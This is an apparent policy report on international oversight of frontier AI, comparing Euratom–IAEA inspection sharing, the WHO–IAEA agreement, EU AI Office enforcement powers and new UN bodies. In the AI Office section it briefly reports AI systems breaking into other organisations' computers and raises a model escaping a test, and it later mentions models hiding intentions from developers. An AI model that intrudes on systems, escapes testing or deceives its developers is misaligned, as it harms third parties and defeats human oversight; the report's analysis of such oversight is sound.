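A new AI agency could take on a similar role by approving private auditors, setting the rules for their independence and checking a sample of their work. This would need far fewer staff than inspecting every developer, and the agency would not have to hold many trade secrets itself. It would be a good first task, since companies are already hiring auditors and no outside body is checking those auditors.

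### Whether consent leads to binding rules

Some good evidence supports the argument that voluntary inspection prepares the way for binding rules. ICAO's early audits trained auditors, tested methods and showed governments how widespread the problems were. Voluntary schemes can also create support for binding rules, because a company that has already paid for an audit loses nothing if the law requires its competitors to pay for one too.

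Something similar has already happened with AI safety policies. In 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and others began publishing policies on how they would handle dangerous models. More companies promised to do so at the Seoul summit in 2024, and in 2025 California legally required it of the largest developers. But publishing a policy demands much less of a company than admitting inspectors, so this is only modest evidence about inspection.

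Voluntary inspection can also become mandatory in practice without any new law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns the law firm's clients that this could happen with the American order on early access. The order sets up review periods, a special tier for "trusted partners" and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A developer outside that tier might find it harder to win security-conscious customers.

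Critics reply that voluntary schemes let companies choose their examiner and give governments an excuse to wait. Both criticisms apply to the White House accord, because the companies hire the auditors and Trump has presented self-policing as an alternative to new rules. The delay matters because models keep improving in the meantime, and governments could claim for years that they were still learning from the voluntary stage. If AI testing followed the IMO's timetable, the tests that began in 2024 would become compulsory in 2034.

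But the critics need to show that binding rules would otherwise have come sooner, which is doubtful in the United States because the Trump administration opposed strict regulation both before and after the accord. An audit in 2027 is better than no audit, as long as nobody mistakes it for an independent finding. The danger is greater in Europe, where compulsory rules already exist, because companies could cite their voluntary audits when asking for exemptions.

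The three older cases suggest that it takes more than trust to make inspection compulsory. Members of ICAO and the IMO accepted more inspection because other countries could penalize refusal by turning away aircraft or delaying ships. Almost every country also sends and receives international flights, so each stood to gain from stricter checks on the others. The nuclear powers faced no such pressure, and the inspections they accepted barely increased.

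Frontier AI currently looks more like the nuclear case. Two countries have most of the leading developers, and the others mainly use what those developers sell. But as customers, these other countries have leverage that countries without nuclear weapons lack, and Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris principles would use it. For example, the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada could all require a report from an approved auditor, even from companies that had signed nothing in Paris.

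Governments could also decide in advance when inspection will stop being voluntary. The IMO's members agreed in 2009 on a timetable for compulsory audits, which began seven years later, so states that had not volunteered knew roughly how long they had before audits became compulsory. The White House accord and the Paris declaration contain no such timetable.

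## How Euratom, the WHO and the IAEA have shared overlapping work

The European Commission's AI Office already has a legal right to examine frontier models under the EU's AI Act, so if governments gave a new agency inspectors, it would not be the first body with that right. The IAEA was in a similar position in Europe around 1970, because Euratom, the European nuclear community, had been inspecting civil nuclear plants there for a decade. The two bodies agreed to share the work in 1973 but took almost twenty more years to stop duplicating much of it. The IAEA and the WHO also both work on radiation and health, under a looser agreement that has caused a much longer dispute.

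### The 1973 agreement between Euratom and the IAEA

Six countries founded Euratom by treaty in 1957. Its inspectors check that operators use nuclear material only for the purposes they declared, and Euratom can punish operators who do not. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) then required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards as well. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the NPT in 1969 but refused to ratify it until they had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA, according to Fischer's *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an official explanation from the time. They had a strong bargaining position because, together with Denmark and Ireland, which joined later, they had more than half of the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons.

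These governments did not want a second full set of inspections. The Soviet Union did not want to rely on Euratom, because it thought Western allies would be inspecting themselves. After seven rounds of talks, the negotiators reached a compromise in which Euratom would keep inspecting and the IAEA would verify Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. The parties signed the agreement in April 1973, and it took effect in 1977.

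A protocol to the IAEA's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973) sets out the routine:

1. Operators report to Euratom, which checks the figures, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA an update every month.
2. The two bodies examine the design of each plant together and agree how much inspection each will do there.
3. Euratom tells the IAEA what its inspectors are going to check, so that the IAEA can decide which inspections to attend.
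4. IAEA inspectors watch Euratom's inspectors at work wherever that is enough for their purposes. They do other checks if the two bodies have agreed on them beforehand, or if an unforeseen need is essential and urgent.
5. Euratom hands over its working papers from the inspections that the IAEA attended, and its reports on the others.

Fischer describes the result as a thin layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's thicker one. For example, if Euratom took 100 samples at a fuel plant, the IAEA might analyse duplicates of 20. Those duplicates serve as a check on all 100 samples, as long as Euratom can't predict which ones the IAEA will choose.

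The agreement also protects the IAEA if Euratom does less than it promised. It limits the amount of IAEA inspection only while Euratom supplies its reports and carries out its own share. A joint liaison committee meets at least once a year to deal with problems. If talks fail, either body or a member state can take a dispute to five arbitrators, whose decision is binding. The relationship agreement between the UN and the IAEA has no comparable procedure for disputes over tasks. However, nobody can take the IAEA Board to arbitration over a finding that it cannot verify where nuclear material has gone, so Euratom could not use a legal dispute to delay a report to the Security Council.

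### Duplicated inspections and the 1992 reform

The 1973 agreement required its parties to avoid unnecessary duplication, but the Euratom and IAEA inspectorates still did a great deal of it. IAEA inspectors observed Euratom's at some plants and formed joint teams with them at others. The European Commission (1979) listed the joint teams among the solutions it had found for carrying out the agreement, and also mentioned "delicate compromises" reached after long and difficult discussions with the IAEA.

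*Safeguards in the European Union*, by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, later gave figures for the waste. In 1990–91, the IAEA spent about 3,000 person-days a year on inspections in these countries. (A person-day is one inspector at a plant for one day.) It used 450 at one uranium fuel plant where its staff worked as observers, more than enough to have somebody there every day of the year. The IAEA took over 300 samples for analysis in 1990, and Euratom probably took at least as many, although about half the total would have been enough. Each body was also developing its own video surveillance system.

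Euratom largely agreed. *How EURATOM evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* (1997) reports that a joint review in 1991 found a high level of duplication. The IAEA was doing far more inspection in these countries than elsewhere and wasting its resources.

In April 1992 Euratom and the IAEA agreed on a New Partnership Approach, which largely ended both the observation and the joint teams. Under its "one job, one person" rule, a single inspector from either body would do a task for both, with quality checks on the work. At an ordinary reactor, for instance, one inspector could make each of the three short visits between the yearly stocktakings. The two bodies would also share laboratories, develop equipment together and replace some visits with cameras. Euratom's staff could install and remove the cameras, because a locating device let the IAEA confirm where each one had been. Staff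 from both bodies reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

Euratom and the IAEA drew separate conclusions from their safeguards work. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its Board in June 1992 that members would accept a real partnership with Euratom but not a "delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA needed access to all the information necessary to reach its own conclusions.

The IAEA's inspection effort in these countries fell by 60 per cent, to about 1,200 person-days a year. At a German uranium fuel plant it fell from 450 to 65. At two plants making fuel that contains plutonium, it fell from about 650 to 330 at one and from about 410 to 290 at the other. These three plants account for 825 of the roughly 1,800 days saved.

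The reform accounts for only part of the time the IAEA saved. Two large facilities had closed, and one of the plutonium fuel plants was not fully operating. The IAEA also dropped inspections that its own rules had never required, which it could have done without a partnership. Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not separate these effects, and their figures leave out Euratom's own inspection days. Still, using one inspector for a job that had taken two must have saved some time, and the IAEA used the savings partly for inspections in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. The reform was also slow. Eighteen months after the signing, the British government said it hoped that negotiations on the new approach would end successfully (Hansard 1993).

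A country that relies on a regional body's inspectors also has to replace them if it leaves. Britain's first safeguards agreement, described in *BREXATOM* (2019), was a three-way deal with the IAEA and Euratom. When Britain left Euratom, it had to negotiate a new agreement with the IAEA and have its own nuclear regulator run a national safeguards system.

### The WHO, the IAEA and the charge of silencing

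The IAEA promotes nuclear energy and sets radiation safety standards, and the WHO deals with the illnesses that radiation can cause. The World Health Assembly approved an agreement between them in May 1959. Article I, reproduced in WHO's *Agreements with Other Intergovernmental Organizations*, requires each body to consult the other before starting a programme in which the other may have a substantial interest, "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". The draft that the IAEA's Board approved in September 1958, published in the IAEA's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958), has the same wording.

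The WHO also recognised that the IAEA had "primary responsibility" for research on atomic energy and its peaceful use. In return, it kept its right to do international health work, including research, "in all its aspects". A study of cancer near a reactor could fall under either description.

The agreement attracted little attention until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Critics then argued that the consultation clause let the IAEA silence the WHO. A campaign called IndependentWHO began a daily vigil at the WHO's offices in Geneva in April 2007, according to a comment article in The Guardian. The campaign called the agreement "a major source of disinformation" about Chernobyl, the news agency IPS reported. Jean Ziegler, a Swiss academic and UN human rights adviser, told IPS that the agreement had led the WHO to leave the victims of nuclear accidents to the IAEA. The Norwegian and French sections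 of WILPF, a women's peace organisation, had also worked for years to have the agreement revised, according to IKFF's *Atomvapen trenger atomkraft* (2025).

The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, alleges that the WHO censored Keith Baverstock, then a radiation scientist on its staff, over findings on uranium ammunition. Baverstock published a paper in 2005, after leaving the WHO. Campaigners also asked why the proceedings of a 2001 meeting on radiation and health, attended by experts from both bodies, had never been published.

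In February 2001 the WHO said that the agreement did not imply the "submission of one organization to the authority of the other". Ten years later its director-general, Margaret Chan, met the protesters. The WHO then repeated that it was free to act independently, and Chan promised to find out what had happened to the 2001 proceedings, according to The Independent's *UN health agency upholds research on nuclear radiation*.

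The agreement's text supports the WHO's position. The clause requires both agencies to seek agreement but does not require them to reach it. Nothing in the text gives the IAEA responsibility for victims, contrary to Ziegler's claim. The WHO can also ask for a revision at any time and, if the talks fail, leave at the end of a calendar year by giving notice before July.

The WHO has also published estimates that went beyond one it made jointly with the IAEA. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN bodies that included both, estimated that the Chernobyl accident might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. The following year a WHO report added about 5,000 possible deaths among people in less contaminated areas.

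The IAEA could still influence the WHO in less visible ways. A WHO official who expects a long argument with the IAEA may drop a project before any consultation begins. The agreement sets no deadline for consultations and does not require either body to publish them, and each may withhold confidential information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the clause has ever changed a study. The missing proceedings could be the result of pressure from the IAEA or of poor organisation.

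The World Health Assembly's resolution *Radiation and health* (May 2026) affirmed the WHO's "principal role in providing guidance on radiation and health", in collaboration with the IAEA, the ITU and others. It asked the director-general to map which bodies have which mandates in the field, identify gaps and report in 2028. The campaigners can welcome the affirmation of the WHO's role, but the resolution does not mention the 1959 agreement, which remains in force.

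The WHO and the IAEA have a clearer arrangement for emergencies. The WHO's *International framework for response* describes a committee of international organisations in which the IAEA is the "prime coordinating agency" for radiation emergencies. After a reactor accident, the IAEA would keep the other organisations informed and the WHO would advise on health. As coordinator, the IAEA cannot decide what medical advice the WHO gives.

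### Five tools for sharing work

The two cases provide five tools that a new AI agency could use with existing bodies.

| Tool | Example | Main weakness | What an AI agreement could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | WHO and IAEA since 1959 | Delay, and suspicion of a hidden veto | A 30-day limit, a published summary, and freedom to go ahead afterwards |
| Joint inspection | Euratom and IAEA before 1992 | Two teams doing one team's work | Joint work only on new methods or disputed results |
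| Reliance on another body's findings | Euratom and IAEA, especially since 1992 | Errors pass from one body to the other | Access to the original records, and random checks |
| Lead agency | IAEA in radiation emergencies | Others may mistake coordination for command | A list of decisions that each body keeps |
| Separate conclusions | Euratom and IAEA | Two bodies may disagree in public | A duty to explain any disagreement |

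An agency's ability to reach its own conclusions matters most when states distrust one another. The IAEA could use Euratom's inspectors and cameras because it was still free to announce that it was not satisfied. The WHO formally had the same freedom, but its use of that freedom was harder to prove because nobody outside the organization could compare its first plans with what it published.

### The powers of the EU's AI Office

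The closest parallel to Euratom in AI is the EU's AI Office. It supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. The providers' legal duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has also been working to delay its separate rules for high-risk AI systems, but this does not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

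The Commission, acting through the Office, can now:

- demand information and documents
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk
- fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out these powers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*,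 2026).

The Office began by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, disclosed that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. The Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

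*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Office might have no authority if an unreleased model escaped from a test in California. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

By 1973 Euratom had been inspecting plants for over a decade, while the Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months. The Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

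### Whether a new agency should inspect again, observe or rely

Suppose the AI Office tests how well an American company's model can carry out cyberattacks, and a new agency has to report on the same model to its member states. The agency could repeat the tests, watch the Office carry them out, or use the Office's results.

If the agency repeated the whole test, it would have the most independent evidence. But it would need its own testers, computing power and access to the model, and the company would have to answer the same questions twice. A full second test makes sense only if the first result is disputed or the danger is exceptional. The 1973 protocol allows the IAEA to make extra checks for similar reasons.

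Observation would cost less, especially if the agency's staff could follow the tests remotely, and it would be a good way to learn the Office's methods in the first year or two. But the IAEA's experience before 1992 suggests that it should not become permanent. An observer spends a working day without producing a new measurement, and sees only the tests that the Office has chosen to run.

The agency could save the most work by relying on the Office's results and checking a random sample. If the Office had run 1,000 test tasks and misreported the results of 30, a sample of 100 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the 30. Recognising a misreported result would be harder, because an AI model may succeed at a task one day and fail the next, whereas a second measurement of the same uranium sample should give almost the same result. The agency would therefore have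 to run each task several times and compare success rates. It could also regrade the model's recorded answers, which takes less work but requires it to trust the recording.

Checking a sample would also not reveal whether the Office had failed to test for something important. The agency would need a say in the test plan, much as the IAEA and Euratom agree in advance on procedures for each type of plant. It would also need the right to add its own tests.

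After a short period of observation, it therefore seems best for the agency to rely on the Office's results in the long term, while checking them. It could then use most of its staff where the Office has little or no authority, such as on models that companies use only internally or sell only outside Europe, provided that the agency's own treaty gave it access. The agency should make this reliance conditional, as the IAEA does with Euratom. If the Office lost half its testers or stopped sharing its records, the agency would increase its own testing.

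The AI Act protects companies' confidential information, which is a legal obstacle to sharing the records. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange this information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements, but does not mention international organisations. The EU would probably have to create a clear legal basis before the Office could give a new agency its working papers.

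The two bodies would also need to agree on what happens in an emergency. If the Commission wanted to recall a dangerous model, having to consult the agency first could delay the recall by days, so the Commission should be able to act at once and consult afterwards. The agency should also be free to warn its members about a model that the Commission considers safe.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

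The Commission may soon have to discuss these questions with other governments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that Brussels was looking towards a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

The United States would be very unlikely to let an international agency judge American companies mainly on the Commission's findings. It has no say in how the AI Office works, and it would worry that secrets supplied to the Commission could reach Chinese staff at the agency. China would have the same worry about its own secrets reaching Americans, and little reason to trust a Western regulator's assessment of a Chinese model. Both are in roughly the same position as the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which would not accept Euratom's assurances about West Germany.

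The 1973 compromise might suit the American and Chinese governments better if each had its own version. Japan insisted on terms as good as Euratom's, and under their 1977 agreement the IAEA makes use of Japan's own national inspections. Similarly, the American AI safety institute could do most of the testing of American models, and a Chinese authority most of the testing of Chinese ones. The agency would check a sample on their premises and publish its own conclusions. Both governments could then keep model weights at home, and neither would have to accept the AI Office's judgement.

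But national testers deserve less trust than Euratom did. Euratom's inspectors come from many countries, so a German plant could not count on being inspected by sympathetic Germans. American and Chinese testers would each answer to a single government, which would have its own companies to protect. China's existing chatbot assessments also focus heavily on whether answers comply with political censorship, which reveals little about the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. The agency would have to check a larger share of the results in both countries, and at first it might have to observe most of the important tests. Both governments would probably resist this scrutiny.

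The United States could also join and later leave, as it did with the WHO. In January 2026 the WHO warned that the American decision to leave made the United States and the world less safe, according to UN News' *US withdrawal from WHO ‘risks global safety’, agency says in detailed rebuttal* (2026). If the United States left an AI agency, the agency would lose access to the American institute's tests. But American companies that kept selling models in Europe would still have to answer to the AI Office, and the agency could keep using the Office's findings as far as EU law allowed.

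## Coordination inside the United Nations without a new agency

The UN has so far responded to AI without founding an agency. Since September 2024 its member states have created an office for digital technology, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI governance, and they expect existing UN bodies to coordinate the rest. This arrangement costs little and does not require states to admit inspectors, which helps explain why governments accepted it. But none of the new bodies can direct existing ones.

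### An inventory written by the agencies

In October 2023 two committees of senior UN officials asked the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI which existing UN institutions and rules could apply to AI. The ITU and UNESCO lead the group, which has more than 40 UN entities as members. The group replied with the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). The Board, which the Secretary-General chairs, is the highest forum for coordination among UN organisations.

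The working group surveyed 57 entities and received 45 replies. It then interviewed ten of them for 45 to 60 minutes each, preferring those that already had AI guidelines or had dealt with similarly complex problems. It also read outside proposals, including Trager and colleagues' plan for certifying states.

The respondents named over 50 laws and other instruments that apply to AI or to related subjects such as data and copyright. Some older texts fit AI well. In 2019, for example, a UN committee on children's rights encouraged states to cover images of "non-existing children" in their laws against child abuse material. The committee did not mention AI, but its advice covers AI-generated images.

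Few of these texts both bind states and deal directly with AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts advising the Secretary-General, lists a selection of them. It includes 27 texts on other subjects that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 specifically about AI, none of them binding. Ignoring UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics therefore does not in itself breach a treaty, although some of the same conduct might violate a human rights convention.

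The working group also found things missing. No internationally coordinated body hears complaints from people whom AI has harmed. The group saw a case for common minimum safety standards and certification, especially for high-risk systems, but its recommendations do not give that job to anyone. They are mostly about using existing resources better:

- present all UN instruments on AI to governments as one "toolbox"
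- link the various UN websites that track AI policy
- hire more AI experts, despite competition from industry
- set up "sandboxes", where governments and others can try out ways of assessing AI risks together.

On existential risk and complex AI-driven attacks, the group recommended only further discussion of whether the UN has a role.

The group doubted that anyone could simply copy the IAEA, ICAO or the IMO. Agreement on nuclear, aviation and shipping safety took decades, and nobody may fly a new type of aircraft before it passes its tests. But companies release AI models at a record pace, some as open-source software that anyone can copy. The group concluded that several UN entities should share the governance of AI.

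That conclusion is somewhat suspect because the entities that answered the survey would receive the work. The group also said that it was not judging the quality of the instruments. Its list of 50 is useful, but it does not show which instruments have changed anyone's behaviour.

### Why the Advisory Body stopped short of an agency

The High-level Advisory Body was more independent of the agencies. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations, and began a twelve-month term in October 2023. They served in a personal capacity, though several worked for AI companies, including James Manyika of Google, one of the two chairs. Their terms of reference explicitly included considering a new international agency for AI.

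*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the declarations from the first AI summits. It found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. It also found that agencies inside the UN had responded to AI separately, without an overall strategy.

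One cause of the confusion within the United Nations is that its agencies deal with different national ministries. UNESCO deals mainly with ministries of education, science and culture, the ITU with telecommunications ministries and the ILO with labour ministries. A country can therefore support one approach to AI at UNESCO in Paris and a different one at the ITU in Geneva without any single minister having decided to. A new agency would not solve this by itself, since governments would have to choose yet another ministry to deal with it.

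The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence did not recommend an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers. The main reasons it gave were that its consultations had shown nobody had yet made the case for one, that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation, and that it wanted proposals the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

The second reason concerns political support, not whether a new agency is needed. States also had little interest in compulsory aviation audits until they saw how many regulators were failing. The first reason was more persuasive in September 2024 than it is now, after the proposals of autumn 2026.

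The members proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat instead of a new agency. The office would report to and advise the Secretary-General, link the work of existing bodies, and support a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. It would borrow staff from bodies such as the ITU and UNESCO. A steering committee of the office and the main agencies would check progress every three months. The office would deal only with civilian AI.

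They also said they might change their minds if AI systems that nobody can control or contain became a prospect, if systems were used that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, or if signs of superintelligence appeared. An agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses.

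If developers were about to produce an uncontrollable system, governments would need inspectors within weeks, but the history of the IAEA and ICAO suggests that they would wait years. The Advisory Body warned that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge. It proposed a "watching brief", in which experts look out for warning signs. But it left the decision to begin negotiations with member states and did not propose a procedure for declaring that a threshold had been crossed. Two governments could therefore read the same expert report and disagree about whether it was time to negotiate.

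Member states could shorten the delay by negotiating the agency's treaty now and agreeing that its inspection powers would start only when a specified event occurred. They would still have to agree on who decides whether it has occurred, a question the Norwegian-Finnish call also leaves open.

### The office, the panel and the dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, member states agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, but did not set up the AI office. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10* records that they wanted an office for digital technology in general, which would "facilitate system-wide coordination" and work closely with existing mechanisms. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) opened on 1 January 2025 and took over from the Secretary-General's technology envoy, according to UN ODET's *A new UN Office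 for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025). ODET calls itself the "system-wide focal point" for these technologies, and UN ODET's *Who we are* describes its job as convening, which includes aligning technical mandates with what member states want. As a focal point, it can receive questions but has no authority over the bodies that have to answer them.

The panel and the dialogue took longer to set up. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted without a vote in August 2025, set out their tasks. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, according to UN ODET's *News and Resources*, and they first met on 3 March. The appointments came 17 months after the decision to create the panel, even though it has no power over anyone.

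The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not join. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Every year the panel produces one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". It may also publish shorter briefs on particular themes, and its chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

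The panel synthesises existing research and has no right to obtain anything from a company. If a developer finds that its unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen and does not publish the finding, the panel may never learn of it. The panel can consult outside experts informally, but they would be bound by any confidentiality agreements they had signed.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together for up to two days a year. Governments formally opened it on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*. The UN General Assembly scheduled the first regular meeting for Geneva in 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, and the second for New York in 2027. Two chairs write a summary of each meeting. The chairs of the 2027 meeting must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about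 priorities, which will contribute to a wider review of the Global Digital Compact.

| Body | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-Agency Working Group | Compare the AI work of its members, suggest joint projects, help to support the panel and the dialogue | Change any member's mandate, budget or programme |
| ODET | Bring UN bodies, governments and companies together, and help to carry out the Global Digital Compact | Give instructions to specialised agencies or regulate companies |
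| Scientific panel | Assess published evidence, report once a year, issue thematic briefs | Prescribe policy, demand access to models or data, cover military AI |
| Global Dialogue | Discuss governance, share experience, agree on common understandings | Make binding rules, inspect anyone, cover military AI |

None of the four can order another UN body to act. The resolution only "encourages" UN bodies to consider the panel's and the dialogue's work, within their own mandates and resources, and this request is limited to building countries' AI capacity. If the panel reported that a common safety test was useless, the ITU could keep recommending it.

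These bodies are also weaker than the ones the Advisory Body proposed. It wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year and states to use it to share serious AI incidents voluntarily. The resolution provides for one meeting and does not list incidents among the topics, although a government could raise one under the heading of safe and secure AI. The Advisory Body also suggested quarterly research digests and special reports on new risks. The panel can use its thematic briefs for these, but it does not have to.

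The exclusion of military AI will be awkward to apply. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to a bank's security team, a criminal and an army. The panel could presumably assess the first two uses but would have to exclude the third, even if the evidence for all three came from the same test.

### How much independence the panel has

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel through administrative guidance and nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for political influence and largely prevailed.

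Governments help to choose the questions for the climate panel, the IPCC, comment on its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers. Each cycle takes six or seven years, but a government that has approved a summary can hardly dismiss it afterwards. The AI panel is faster and can be blunter because no government approves its text, but this also makes it easier for a minister to ignore a finding he or she dislikes. Speed seems the better choice for a technology that changes every few months, although a new model can still make a yearly report out of date soon after publication.

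Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Oweke points out that four of its 40 members nonetheless work mainly for large American technology companies. Excluding all company researchers would have removed many of the people who know most about frontier models. It is therefore probably more workable to have members disclose their interests, provided that those with an interest take no part in the relevant chapters.

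Negotiators also wanted protection from the UN itself. According to Oweke, UN entities compete for digital mandates because donors are giving less. They lobby governments to strengthen their own roles and weaken others', and they sometimes give self-serving advice about the rules. States therefore limited the UN to administrative support and refused to make ODET the panel's secretariat. The resolution spreads this support across the UN system, including the working group that the ITU and UNESCO lead. Because states did not trust a single office with this work, the office that the Advisory Body proposed as "glue" lost one of its main intended jobs.

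Oweke was on the losing side of one of these arguments and is not a neutral witness, but the complaint about competition fits the duplication that the Secretary-General's review of mandates found. It also suggests that the working group has a conflict of interest, since it would need to point out overlaps among its own members.

### Who could end a duplicated programme

Suppose Kenya complained that the ITU, UNESCO and UNDP were all asking its officials the same questions about AI readiness, and wanted a single questionnaire.

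The working group could compare the three questionnaires and propose a common one. ODET could host the meeting. If all three bodies agreed, the problem would be solved in a few months without anyone needing new authority. That is the best argument for the present system, which may often be enough for technical matters like this one.

If UNESCO refused, however, the other two could do nothing. The General Assembly can instruct UNDP, which is part of the UN, but can only make recommendations to specialised agencies such as UNESCO and the ITU. The Secretary-General chairs the board on which the heads of these agencies sit but is not their superior. Kenya would have to persuade other members of UNESCO to change UNESCO's programme. It would probably send somebody from its education ministry to do so, while its telecommunications ministry handled the ITU.

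Donors can coordinate UN bodies more quickly when nobody has the legal power to do so. UNDP depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions, so a government that pays for UNDP's assessments could make a shared questionnaire a condition of its funding. But donors will use this influence for their own priorities, and the countries that have to fill in the questionnaires are rarely the ones that pay.

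### One central body or many specialised ones

The dispute over whether one organisation should govern AI predates the current proposals. *International AI Institutions* treats new institutions as only one of several approaches to governing AI internationally. The most systematic comparison is probably *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), in which Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked for lessons in the history of other international regimes.

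A central body can have more political power than a collection of small ones. It is also more efficient, because states pay for one secretariat and send delegates to one place. This efficiency matters most to small ministries with a single AI official, whereas the United States can send a separate team to each body.

A central body can, however, be slow to create and change. A single failure affects everything that depends on it, and a company or government that wants to influence the rules has only one body to capture. The World Trade Organization has both the strength and the weakness of a central body. Its rulings changed the American ban on shrimp imports, but a single member could shut down its appeals process.

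Spreading governance across several bodies does not prevent capture by companies, though. Companies take part in drafting ITU standards, and a small committee that few governments watch may be easier to influence than a well-known agency. Procedure probably matters more than the number of bodies. When the WHO wrote its guidance on regulating AI in health, it took technical advice from companies, passed it through a separate group of experts and left the decision to member states. A central agency could use the same procedure.

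Cihon, Maas and Kemp also describe a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Governments often weaken a treaty to bring in a reluctant power. In 2015 they left the emissions targets in the Paris climate agreement non-binding, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. An AI agency open to all countries would face the same pressure. With separate bodies, a small group of countries can adopt strict rules while a larger group agrees on mild ones.

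With several bodies to choose from, states can also take a question to the one most likely to give the answer they want. This can undermine rules, but also get around a deadlock. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for a while and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or proved inadequate.

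Six years later, the evidence is mixed. The joint standards work of the ITU, ISO and IEC looks like self-organisation, but the Advisory Body found that UN agencies had acted without a strategy, and Oweke's account of their lobbying is also evidence against self-organisation.

### The case for leaving AI to each field's own experts

Another argument for spreading AI work across existing agencies is that AI raises different problems in each field. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination gives the example of cervical cancer screening, where the WHO has worked on using AI. Doctors have to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable and what happens to a patient after a false alarm. An AI agency's engineers could measure the error rate but would have no special knowledge of either question. The same is true of aircraft controls, where ICAO is already considering how AI fits its safety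 rules.

Narrow subjects are also easier to agree on. The working group noted that governments protected the ozone layer by focusing on specific chemicals, and made progress on tobacco through specific measures such as bans on smoking in public places. By analogy, states might agree on rules for AI in medical devices long before they could agree on rules for AI as a whole.

This is convincing when AI is part of something that a UN body already covers, but much less so for general-purpose models. One model may summarise medical records, help to plan flights and write software for a bank. The WHO would ask whether its summaries are accurate, and ICAO whether its flight plans are safe. Neither would have a reason to test whether the model hides its intentions from its developers or can break into other computers, because those abilities fall outside health and aviation.

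Specialised bodies also tend to deal with a technology once somebody uses it in their field, but a frontier model can be dangerous before then. A developer may run a model internally for months to write code and do research. During that time the model, being neither a medical device nor an aircraft part, would fall outside every sector's rules. Better coordination between the WHO and ICAO would not change that.

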